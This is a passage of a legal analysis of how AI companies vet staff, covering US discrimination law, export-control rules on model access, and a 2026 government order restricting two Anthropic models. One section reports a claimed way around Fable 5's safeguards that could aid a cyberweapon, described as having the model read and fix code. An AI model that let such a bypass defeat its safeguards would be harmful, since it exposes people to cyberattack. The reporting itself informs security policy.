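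Lyons could reply that some findings are too sensitive to share while an investigation continues. The federal exception for government agencies suggests a compromise. It delays the person's copy and removes the classified parts, but still gives her the rest. Congress could allow the same for reports on the few people with access to model weights, with an independent official approving each delay. A real agent would eventually learn something, but by then the company would have had time to cut off her access and call the FBI.

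## Citizenship, nationality and national origin

A company that follows every rule on background reports can still break the law by its choice of whom to check and whom to reject. The most important statutes are three federal laws (Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, section 1324b and section 1981) and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Each protects a different set of people, so a rejection that is lawful under one can make the company liable for damages under another.

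### Title VII and the Espinoza case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it does not list citizenship. It covers pay, assignments and other conditions of work as well as hiring and dismissal, so it applies when a company hires someone and then denies her access to the model weights because she was born in Iran.

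The leading case on that omission is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973). Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in the United States, applied to Farah, a clothing company, for work as a seamstress in 1969. Farah turned her down because it did not hire foreigners. The Court held, with one dissent, that this was not discrimination by national origin. The federal government had kept most non-citizens out of its own civil service since 1914, and the majority did not believe that Congress had meant to forbid private employers to do the same.

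Farah's hiring helped its case because it showed that the company was not using citizenship as a cover for excluding people of Mexican ancestry. More than 96% of its San Antonio employees had Mexican ancestry, and the job Espinoza wanted went to a citizen with a Spanish surname. The Court warned that Title VII does forbid a citizenship rule that has "the purpose or effect" of discriminating by national origin. An employer could not, for example, hire foreigners of Anglo-Saxon background and refuse those of Mexican ancestry. Justice William Douglas dissented. He thought the distinction between citizenship and national origin was unreal, because people are foreigners only if they were born somewhere else.

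An AI company that refused all noncitizens for a job could rely on *Espinoza* in a Title VII suit. A company that refused Chinese citizens but hired Canadians and Germans would have a much weaker defense. Nearly everyone its rule excluded would be of Chinese national origin, and its Canadian and German hires would show that it did not object to foreign citizenship as such.

### Who has protection under section 1324b

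In 1986 Congress filled part of the gap left by *Espinoza*. The rule, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020), bars employers with more than three staff from firing or refusing to hire a "protected individual" because of citizenship status. The protected groups are US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum, and permanent residents who have not missed the deadline to apply for citizenship. Someone on a temporary work visa, such as the H-1B visa that many AI researchers hold, has no claim under this rule.

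Permanent residents lose their protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which for most is after five years. Those who apply on time but are still not citizens two years later keep their protection only if they can show that they are actively pursuing their application. Time the government spends processing the application does not count toward the two years.

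A person's protection can change during one job, as Linwei Ding's did at Google. He was not yet a permanent resident when Google hired him in 2019 and presumably held a temporary visa, so Google could have turned him down over his citizenship without breaking section 1324b. After he became a permanent resident in 2021, Google could not have lawfully dismissed him for that reason.

The section covers hiring, dismissal and paid recruitment, so it probably does not reach a company that hires a permanent resident and then bars her from the model weights because she is not a citizen, although other statutes may. It also lets an employer prefer a citizen to an equally qualified non-citizen, but not to a permanent resident who is the better engineer.

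Section 1324b also forbids national-origin discrimination by employers too small to be covered by Title VII. An AI startup with ten staff therefore cannot reject an applicant because she was born in China, whatever visa she holds.

A rejected applicant has 180 days to complain to the Justice Department, which then has 120 days to decide whether to take the case to an administrative law judge. If the department does not take the case, the applicant may be able to bring it herself. The statute sets the penalty for a first offence at $250 to $2,000 for each person discriminated against, and inflation adjustments have since more than doubled those figures. Back pay can be far larger at a company where researchers earn several hundred thousand dollars a year, though the judge subtracts what the person earned elsewhere.

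### Section 1981 and California law

Congress passed Section 1981 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code after the Civil War to protect freed slaves. It gives everyone in the United States the same right to make contracts, including employment contracts, "as is enjoyed by white citizens". In *Espinoza*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether this protects non-citizens from discrimination by private employers, because the plaintiffs had raised the point too late.

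Lower courts have disagreed about whether Section 1981, a federal civil rights law, protects non-citizens from discrimination by private parties. The federal appeals court that covers Texas held in 1987 that it does not. Congress amended the section in 1991 to make clear that it applies to private discrimination, and in 1998 the federal appeals court in New York held that non-citizens could use it against private parties. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in California, read the section to protect non-citizens in *Sagana v. Tenorio* (2004). In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024), it held that US citizens have the same protection. Purushothaman Rajaram, a naturalised American, had alleged that Meta passed him over for visa holders whom it could pay less.

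In California, a researcher on a work visa can probably sue a company that refuses to hire her because she is not a U.S. citizen, although Title VII and section 1324b give her no such claim. This is uncertain because neither Ninth Circuit ruling involved an employer with a security reason for its decision. She would also have to prove that the discrimination was intentional and that she would have got the job without it.

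Section 1981 is probably the most expensive federal discrimination law for a large AI company to break. Title VII caps damages for distress and punishment at $300,000 a person, even against the largest employers, and requires applicants to go to an agency before suing. Section 1981 has no such cap or requirement. The Supreme Court held in 1987, in the case of a professor of Arab descent, that section 1981 also covers ancestry, so an American of Chinese descent could sue under it too.

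California's Fair Employment and Housing Act bars employers with five or more staff from discriminating by national origin or ancestry. State regulations define national origin to include marriage to, or association with, people from a particular country. They also forbid discrimination over immigration status unless the employer proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that federal immigration law requires it. Export law is not immigration law, so a company that refused someone because of an export rule might not fit that exception, and would then have to argue that federal law overrides the state's regulation.

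### Exceptions for security and legal requirements

Title VII lets an employer reject someone who does not meet a national-security requirement for the job, but the requirement must come from a security programme under a statute or an executive order. A security clearance is the usual example. The California Act has a similar exception for decisions based on federal or state security regulations. A company's own policy does not qualify, even if it copies RAND's security levels. Advice from a government agency under the June 2026 memorandum probably would not qualify either, because companies can ignore it.

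Section 1324b allows an employer to restrict hiring by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. If a Pentagon contract requires that only citizens work on a project, the company may keep noncitizens off that project, but it may not apply the limit to its other engineers for convenience.

A genuine requirement protects an employer only if the employer applies it to everyone. In the Ninth Circuit's *Zeinali v. Raytheon Company* (2011), the defence contractor had dismissed Hossein Zeinali, an engineer of Iranian descent, after the Defense Department refused him a clearance. Courts seldom review such refusals, but Zeinali was challenging Raytheon's requirement, not the government's decision. He argued that the work did not really require a clearance and produced evidence that Raytheon had kept non-Iranian engineers who lacked one. He had sued under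 the California Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary, *Zeinali v. Raytheon Co* (2011). The appeals court sent his claim back to the lower court to give him a chance to prove discrimination, without finding that Raytheon had discriminated.

An AI company could make the same mistake by enforcing a voluntary standard unevenly. If it dismissed a Chinese-born engineer for failing a six-monthly screening, and her lawyers found that two colleagues born in Ohio had skipped theirs, the screening policy would be evidence against the company.

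### Four candidates for one job

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco is filling a job with access to model weights. No law, contract or government order limits who may hold the job, and no hire would require an export licence.

| Candidate | May the company refuse them for their citizenship? | May it ask about family abroad? | May it ask only them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-born citizen | No. Sections 1324b and 1981 both forbid it. | Yes, if the question is relevant to the job. | Not because of her ancestry, for example because she has a Chinese surname. |
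| Naturalised citizen born in China | No, and it may not hold his earlier visa against him. | Yes, on the same condition. | No. Picking him out for his birthplace is national-origin discrimination. |
| Permanent resident | No, while section 1324b protects her. If she has missed her date to apply for citizenship, section 1981 probably still does. | Yes, on the same condition. | Not because of her country of origin. Asking all non-citizens and no citizens is also risky under section 1981. |
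| Chinese national on a work visa | Title VII and section 1324b permit a rule against all visa holders, but section 1981 probably does not. A rule against Chinese nationals alone probably breaks Title VII too. | Yes, on the same condition. | Probably not. The company may ask for his immigration status if the job involves export-controlled technology. |

Naturalised candidates have more protection than many employers assume. The Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision* explains that citizenship status includes a person's "current or prior immigration status". A company that gave only native-born Americans access to its model weights would therefore violate both section 1324b and Title VII.

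The fourth row depends heavily on the assumption about export licences. If the job involved controlled technology, the company might need government permission to show it to him, which would give it a much better reason to keep him off the work. Declining to sponsor a new visa also differs from refusing applicants of a particular nationality, and employers do it routinely.

The law permits the question about family in every row because none of the federal statutes bans the question itself. But asking it creates a risk if the company later rejects the applicant. If she answered that her parents live in Chengdu, she has good evidence that the company knew this when it decided. California also forbids questions unrelated to the job that express a preference by national origin. A company would have trouble showing that a question about a receptionist's relatives is related to her job.

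### Asking everyone the same questions

The legally safest way to screen for foreign influence is to ask every candidate for the same job the same questions, whatever their citizenship or national origin. A naturalised citizen then cannot cite American-born colleagues who were not asked as evidence of discrimination. Asking everyone is also better for security, because a form meant only for people born in China would have missed Ahmad Abouammo, the American at Twitter who took Saudi money.

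Questions about what a candidate has done or what has happened to her are easier to defend than questions about her origin. A company can ask whether a foreign government, university or business has paid her in the past five years, whether she has applied to a talent programme, and whether anyone connected with a foreign state has asked about her work. But asking where her parents were born amounts to asking for her national origin.

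US arms export rules offer a partial model. Just Security notes that under one provision, nationality alone does not bar a person from technical data about weapons, and some employers may instead screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing business ties, and continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals. The last item would cover an engineer who regularly phones her mother in Shanghai, so a company that copied the list in full would bring back much of the reliance on nationality that the list was meant to avoid.

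A company that gives every candidate the same form can still discriminate if it scores their answers differently. Suppose a sister in Shanghai counts against a candidate and a sister in Paris does not. The company could reply that it is judging how the Chinese state behaves, as officials who decide on security clearances do. But those officials have legal authority to reason this way, while the company would have to persuade a judge or jury that it was not simply marking people down for being Chinese. Guidance issued in 2016 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, treats bias over the origin of someone's relatives or friends as national-origin discrimination. The guidance was still in effect in December 2025, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*. Holding follow-up interviews only with people from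 one country carries the same risk.

Even a form that a company scores fairly can lead to a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule excludes one group far more than others. Suppose 100 people of Chinese origin and 400 others apply, and the company rejects 30 of the first group and 20 of the others because of their answers, for pass rates of 70% and 95%. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's. Here it is about 74%.

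The company would then have to prove that the form was related to the job and necessary for the business. That would be hard, because no published study shows that such a form catches spies at private companies. Even if the company succeeded, the applicants could win by showing that it had refused to adopt an equally effective measure with less effect on one group. Two-person approval for copying model weights is an obvious candidate, since it applies to everyone, wherever their relatives live.

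Federal officials have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. Under a plan that took effect on 4 June 2026, the EEOC will not start or continue lawsuits over disparate impact, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Issues New National Enforcement Plan for FY 2025-FY2029* (2026). By October it was also close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines meant to help employers avoid accidental discrimination, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue on their own, and California law allows similar claims.

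A company can lower the risk by deciding in writing, before anyone applies, which answers will lead to an interview and who will conduct it.

### General Motors and SpaceX

Many employers have made mistakes about citizenship in hiring because they misread export law, which can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person in an American office as an export. The Justice Department published guidance for these employers in April 2023 and later revised it (*How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws*, 2024). Its main point is that the two sets of US export regulations contain no hiring requirements. An employer may need a licence to show controlled items to a foreign person, but permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

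The department therefore advises employers not to tell applicants that export rules require a particular citizenship. It accepts that a company may have to ask for proof of immigration status, but says the company should ask only people whose jobs involve controlled items and explain why. The company should also keep this check separate from Form I-9, which is used to verify every new employee's right to work. Employees may choose which of the accepted documents to show for that form, and many choose ones that do not reveal their immigration status.

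General Motors combined its export-control check with its check of new hires' work authorization. The Justice Department found that, from at least July 2019 until May 2021, this led the company to demand specific, unnecessary documents from newly hired non-citizens. Until at least September 2021, it also required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 in penalties, retrain its staff and separate the checks. It had apparently been trying to obey export law, but the department objected to how it did so. An AI company that builds its first technology control plan in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

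The SpaceX case is better known. Export law lets the company hire permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum for any job it could give a citizen, although the case has left many people believing that SpaceX may not hire foreigners because rockets are close to weapons. SpaceX may also hire visa holders for work that does not involve controlled technology, or apply for permission to show them the technology, though the government normally refuses permission for arms data for some nationalities, including Chinese. A company may have good practical reasons to turn away visa holders, but no export rule forbids it to employ them.

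In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX under section 1324b. It alleged that from at least September 2018 to May 2022 the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had refused to hire them, while claiming that export law required this. According to the suit, the only noncitizens SpaceX hired from September 2018 to September 2020 were permanent residents. The jobs included cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers, which made the export argument harder to believe.

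SpaceX denied wrongdoing. In a court filing that November, quoted in General Counsel News' *US Department of Justice Drops Immigration Case Against SpaceX*, it said that export law puts "strict limitations on whom it can employ". Its main defence, though, was that the administrative law judges who hear section 1324b cases hold office unconstitutionally, and a federal court in Texas halted the proceedings on that ground. They stayed on hold for over a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Seeks to Drop SpaceX Anti-Immigrant Hiring Accusations* (2025).

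The Justice Department dropped the case a month after Donald Trump returned to office, when Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, was one of his closest advisers. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* (2025) records that an administrative law judge dismissed it "with prejudice" on 24 February 2025, so the department cannot bring the same claims again. The Texas court then dismissed SpaceX's own suit because nothing remained to decide. No judge ruled on whether the company had discriminated, so the outcome gives other employers no support for a rule against refugees. The argument about the judges is also still available to the next company the department takes before them.

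### What the agencies pursue in 2026

Since 2025 the Justice Department has used section 1324b mainly against companies that prefer visa holders to American workers. Most of the large cases concern PERM, the process for sponsoring a foreign employee for permanent residence. The employer must first advertise the job in good faith and find no qualified American worker. Companies that already have the foreign employee in the job are tempted to advertise it where few applicants will see it.

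OpenAI settled such a case in August 2026 for $3.2 million, made up of $1.2 million in penalties and a fund of up to $2 million for people who lost the chance of a job. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, the company left its PERM jobs off its careers website, required applicants to mail in paper applications and advertised on the radio late at night. Fewer than ten jobs were at issue, so the settlement came to more than $350,000 per job.

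OpenAI denied the findings. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* covers five advertisements at OpenAI between June 2023 and April 2025 and one at Statsig, a software firm it owns. The companies must report on this recruitment every six months for three years. The settlement fund is open to anyone who met the minimum qualifications and belonged to a group protected under section 1324b when they applied. A refugee or a recent permanent resident born in China therefore counts as one of the "U.S. workers" whom the settlement is meant to compensate.

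Other technology companies have paid more. Instacart agreed in October 2026 to pay up to $5 million over similar paper applications, while maintaining that it had followed the law, according to Boston 25 News' *Instacart settles federal claims of discrimination against US-born job seekers*. Facebook settled for $14 million in 2021 and Apple for $25 million in 2023. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Oversees a Record $18.25 Million Back-Pay Distribution* reports that the workers' share of Apple's settlement has been paid out. Smaller firms have settled over job advertisements. The Justice Department pursued one company whose AI tool had written advertisements open only to people with certain visas, and it obtained $255,420 in penalties from a recruiter called Compunnel.

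The EEOC has moved the same way. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, made "anti-American" national-origin discrimination one of her priorities in the June plan, according to Cooley's *EEOC Issues New National Enforcement Plan* (2026). The agency also joined the Justice Department in the Instacart case, where the two relied on Title VII as well as section 1324b, according to Hindustan Times' *US secures $5 million settlement after Instacart accused of favoring visa holders* (2026). The use of Title VII is bold because a preference for visa holders concerns immigration status, which *Espinoza* distinguished from national origin. The EEOC would presumably have to show that the preference was a cover for bias against people of American origin or had the effect of discriminating against them. Instacart settled, so no court tested the theory.

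These cases pull AI companies in the opposite direction from the senators' letters. The Justice Department may act against a company that favours a Chinese researcher already on its staff when it sponsors her for permanent residence, and the researcher may sue if the company closes its best jobs to Chinese nationals. None of these settlements concerns a company that rejected people for fear of spying. The EEOC filed only about 97 substantive lawsuits nationwide in the year to September 2026, by Littler's (2026) count, so a rejected applicant is much more likely to rely on her own lawyer or on California's Civil Rights Department. She has three years to complain to the state, so someone an AI company rejects in December 2026 because she was born in China can still complain in the autumn of 2029, under a different president.

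## Export controls that sort staff by nationality

Hiring law generally forbids American companies to treat staff differently because of their nationality, but export law sometimes requires it. For example, a Canadian engineer and a Chinese engineer may need different permission to read the same file. The two conflict less often than many employers fear, because export law limits who may see certain information, not who may have a job, and the ban on citizenship discrimination makes an exception only for limits that a law requires. But in June 2026 the US government used export law to bar Anthropic's foreign staff from two of the company's models.

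### How showing someone a file becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial goods, software and know-how, including those with military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and the technical data needed to design, make or use them. Under both sets of rules, a company that shows controlled information to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's country, a transfer lawyers call a deemed export.

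The company must first decide whether the information is controlled. Under the commercial rules, technology means information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. BIS keeps a list of the technology that needs a licence for some or all countries, such as methods for producing certain dangerous pathogens. Most of what an AI company's staff read is not on that list, and published information is generally outside the rules altogether.

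The company then has to decide whether it would be releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule covers technology and source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. In 2016 BIS said that neither a brief look at an item nor the mere possibility of access is necessarily a release. By that reasoning, an engineer with a password to a folder of controlled designs has not received them until she opens one.

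A release needs a licence only if the list requires one for that person's country and no exception applies. According to Just Security, some exceptions let nationals of partner countries see certain controlled technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

### Which country counts

Under the commercial rules, a person's country is the one where she most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Under section 120.50 of the stricter arms rules, showing her technical data counts as an export to every country where she has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident.

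| Engineer working in San Francisco | Country under the commercial rules | Countries under the arms rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | China |
| Born in China, now only a Canadian citizen, on a work visa | Canada | China and Canada |
| Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Canada, on a US work visa | Canada | China and Canada |
| Chinese citizen with US permanent residence | None, because she is not a foreign person | None |
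| Iranian citizen with asylum in the United States | None, for the same reason | None |

The engineer in the second row may have left China as a small child. She could probably read a controlled chemical process at work on the same terms as any other Canadian, but the State Department would treat her as Chinese if the process were for a weapon. Both restrictions would end when she became a US permanent resident, even though her family and loyalties would be the same.

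### A licence for one employee

The company, not the employee, applies for the licence. Under the commercial rules, each application covers one foreign person and includes her CV, which officials read for signs that she might pass the technology on. They can approve the application on condition that the company follows particular safeguards.

In the Federal Register in January 2025, BIS estimated that submitting its form takes 29.6 minutes, though that can hardly include working out which technology the employee would see. The agencies then have 90 days under a 1995 executive order to resolve the application or refer it to the president, and some steps don't count toward that limit.

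Until the licence arrives, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work. It can still employ her and give her other projects, which is easy at a large company with plenty of unrestricted research. A startup that hired her for one restricted project might have nothing else for her to do.

### Model weights and the rule of January 2025

Until 2025, export controls on AI dealt almost entirely with chips. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most advanced models to the control list. The rule covered models with unpublished weights trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, except those weaker than the best model whose weights were already public. BIS admitted that training computation was only a stand-in for what a model can do.

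A company would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. BIS planned to refuse most applications, except those for 18 partner countries including Britain, Japan and Germany. It reasoned that weights are easy to copy, so a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model.

The rule did not apply to most staff, because BIS exempted deemed exports to employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. A Chinese citizen on a work visa could therefore have opened the weights at OpenAI without a licence, although taking them to Beijing would still have been an export. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the exemption covered only "permanent regular employees", so a contractor from a vendor might have needed a licence for the same work.

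Companies never had to comply with the rule, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation. The formal withdrawal came eighteen months later, when a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deleted the entry for weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

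Weights may still legally count as technology, and according to Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release. But the list has no entry for weights, so a company generally needs no licence to let a foreign engineer work on them. The main exception is a company that has received an individual order from BIS.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The models had similar foundations, but Fable 5 was for the public and had extra restrictions on subjects such as hacking and biology, while only trusted partners could use Mythos 5 (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026).

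At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick told the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before making either model available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff (News Times, 2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report that the company risked criminal charges if it did not.

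Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS can privately tell one company that it now needs a licence. BIS had sent such letters before to limit chip sales to China. This one rested on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is section 744.22 of the commercial rules, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

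Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign persons, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

### What each side argued

The government's account came mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. The administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Sacks said the company refused. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

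In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration was minor. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a general way around them, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in a statute.

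Outsiders can't judge how serious the flaw was, because the government gave its evidence only verbally, even to Anthropic. Neither side publicly accused an Anthropic employee of anything. The alleged danger was that a customer could get past the filters. Foreign staff lost access because the deemed export rule treats giving a foreign engineer in San Francisco access as an export to her home country. Rozenshtein warned that a control on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

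### The exemption and the end of the order

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. He wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were now in place. Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again without a licence, and so could the organisations on an approved list and their foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms or the list.

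He left the order on Fable 5 as it was, so for the next few days Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use the model reserved for trusted partners but not the more restricted version for the public. This is hard to explain as a judgement about the risk employees posed. It makes more sense if the department was mainly negotiating over the public release and dealt with employees as part of that.

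Lutnick lifted the whole requirement, including its coverage of deemed exports, on 30 June in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that the suspension lasted 18 days. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Neither he nor Anthropic has said in detail what changed.

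Anthropic's privacy policy now allows the company to collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that information, Anthropic could respond to another such order by cutting off only foreign persons. American customers would be better off, but foreign staff would not, and they would have fewer allies in getting the order lifted.

### Whether using a model is an export at all

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might want to control: the weights, the dangerous answers a model can give, and any use of the model. The legal case is strongest for weights and weakest for use.

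Customers send questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. Rozenshtein writes that the House thought this necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American software online.

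The department could respond that distillation lets a rival copy a model from its outputs, so giving access to the model amounts to handing over the technology. This argument is unconvincing, according to Harvard Law Review, because a skilled programmer can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rule excludes object code. The section on military intelligence also fits badly, since it concerns particular countries, whereas Lutnick applied it to every foreign person worldwide.

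An argument about a model's individual answers is harder to dismiss. If an employee asks an unreleased model how to produce a controlled pathogen and the model gives a correct, unpublished method, the company has arguably released controlled technology to her. That could justify requiring a licence for particular work, but not banning her from using the model for everything else.

If these objections are right, the June order was on its firmest legal ground when applied to the few foreign employees who could open the weights. Most of Anthropic's foreign staff, who presumably used the models much as customers did, would have had a good case against it. Legion, an American legal technology company with Canadian developers who had lost access, sued the department on 23 June, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It dropped the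 case once the order ended, as Sawicki reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026), so no judge has ruled on these objections.

### What has followed since

No general rule on foreign staff and AI models appears to have followed. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Other companies have only the published letters as guidance, and those named two models from one developer.

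The main new control in the November 2026 rule restricts sales of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It matters indirectly for staff because BIS, which had previously advised that providing computing power is not an export, now claims some authority over it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a significant exception to guidance the cloud industry relied on. A company citing BIS's earlier opinions to fight another order like June's would now have a slightly weaker case than it would have had in the summer.

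Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead put the most capable models in a temporary category on its control list, with published technical thresholds. Companies could then work out in advance which models need a licence and for whom. But a standing restriction would replace an occasional one, and foreign staff would be better off only if BIS repeated the exemption for employees that it wrote in 2025.

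### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have long had foreign staff working near controlled technology. They manage this with a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access the technology and how. According to Just Security's summary, BIS guidance lists six elements for such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and internal compliance checks.

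A chemicals firm, for example, might keep the controlled process in a locked laboratory and a restricted folder, know the immigration status of everyone with a key, and regularly check the list of keyholders against its licences. Such a plan works because the firm knows where its controlled information is.

A record of which files an employee opened may not show all the controlled information the employee has seen at an AI company, because a model can produce controlled information that was in no file, in reply to a question that nobody expected. Just Security therefore recommends that AI companies log what staff ask their internal models and what the models answer. The logs could deter misuse and would give the company evidence if it had to report a violation. They would also contain a great deal of private and half-formed thinking by honest researchers.

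Screening would follow Just Security's three tiers of access, in which staff who use or test unreleased models answer questions about their foreign ties. The top tier would include anyone who could switch off a model's safeguards and the few who could move the weights. The government could help with this vetting under the White House memorandum of June 2026.

### The substantive contacts test

The questions about foreign ties come from section 126.18 of the arms rules. It covers approved foreign companies that receive American weapons data and employ people from third countries, such as a British firm with an engineer from Vietnam. The firm can give him the data without further State Department approval if the British government has cleared him, or if the firm has screened him for "substantive contacts" with countries to which the United States restricts arms sales.

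Contacts with a restricted country include having a home there, receiving pay from it, traveling there regularly, having business ties there and continuing to deal with its agents or nationals. An employee who has such contacts with the most restricted countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

Since section 126.18 is for foreign firms, an American AI company could not rely on it to show weapons data to its own staff. It could only copy the test into its control plan. The known cases suggest that testing only foreign persons would be a mistake. The test would have flagged Linwei Ding for his long stay in China and his work for a startup there, but a plan that screened only foreign persons would have skipped him because he was a permanent resident.

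Saudi Arabia, a large buyer of American weapons, is not on the State Department's restricted list, so Abdulrahman Alfozan's alleged messages with a Saudi royal would not have counted as substantive contacts, even if he had reported every one. The list reflects American foreign policy, not which governments want AI models, so a company worried about theft of AI secrets would need to ask about ties to any foreign government.

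### Cost, delay and refusal

The burden of licensing depends mostly on how many people need a licence. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 30% are foreign persons. If all the foreign staff needed a licence to use its newest model, the company would file 1,500 applications, each with its own CV and wait. If the company instead followed RAND's SL3 limits and gave only 170 people access to the weights, and only the foreign staff among them needed a licence, it would file 51, assuming the same 30% share. A control plan that limits sensitive work to a few people therefore reduces the burden far more than faster processing would.

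Licensing delays do more damage in AI than in most other industries subject to these rules. An aircraft part may stay in production for decades, so a three-month wait for an engineer's licence matters little. In AI, three months is a large part of the time between one model and the next. By the time the licence arrived, the work it covered might be finished, and the engineer might have taken a job with a rival that could employ her immediately.

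Under the arms rules, a company has almost no chance of getting a licence for a Chinese national, because the State Department's policy is to deny such licences. Under section 120.50, the same applies to people who gave up Chinese citizenship long ago but have not yet become American permanent residents. The company often can't tell beforehand whether a model's answer will fall under these rules or the commercial ones, under which a licence is possible.

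Just Security proposes keeping the affected staff off work meant to draw weapons information out of a model, such as some chemical and biological tests, and letting them use models for everything else. This would affect most Chinese researchers little, because few people do such tests. It would be a real loss to someone who had made her career in testing models for these dangers, and the company would have to show that the arms rules covered the tests it excluded her from.

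The remedy also depends on staff getting weapons information only when they look for it. Some internal models lack the filters that public versions have, so an ordinary researcher might get controlled data by accident. The company could reduce that risk by leaving the filters on for everyone except named people whose work requires them off. It would then need to check immigration status only for that small group, and a Chinese engineer debugging code would use the same filtered model as an American colleague.

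## Lie detectors, health, credit, social media and politics

Officials who vet people for US security clearances can give them lie-detector tests, ask about their mental health and read their credit reports. An AI company that copies these methods may break other laws even if it satisfies most discrimination law by asking every candidate for a job the same questions. Federal and California law bar private employers from using some of these methods at all, and allow others only for certain jobs or after a conditional offer.

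### Lie detectors

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or even suggesting that an applicant or employee take a lie-detector test. Under the Labor Department's regulations, a company also may not ask for the results of a test that someone else gave. Software that analyses voice stress counts as a lie detector, so a company could not run it on recorded interviews. Written honesty tests do not count, so the Act would still allow written versions of the occasional integrity tests that RAND suggests at SL4.

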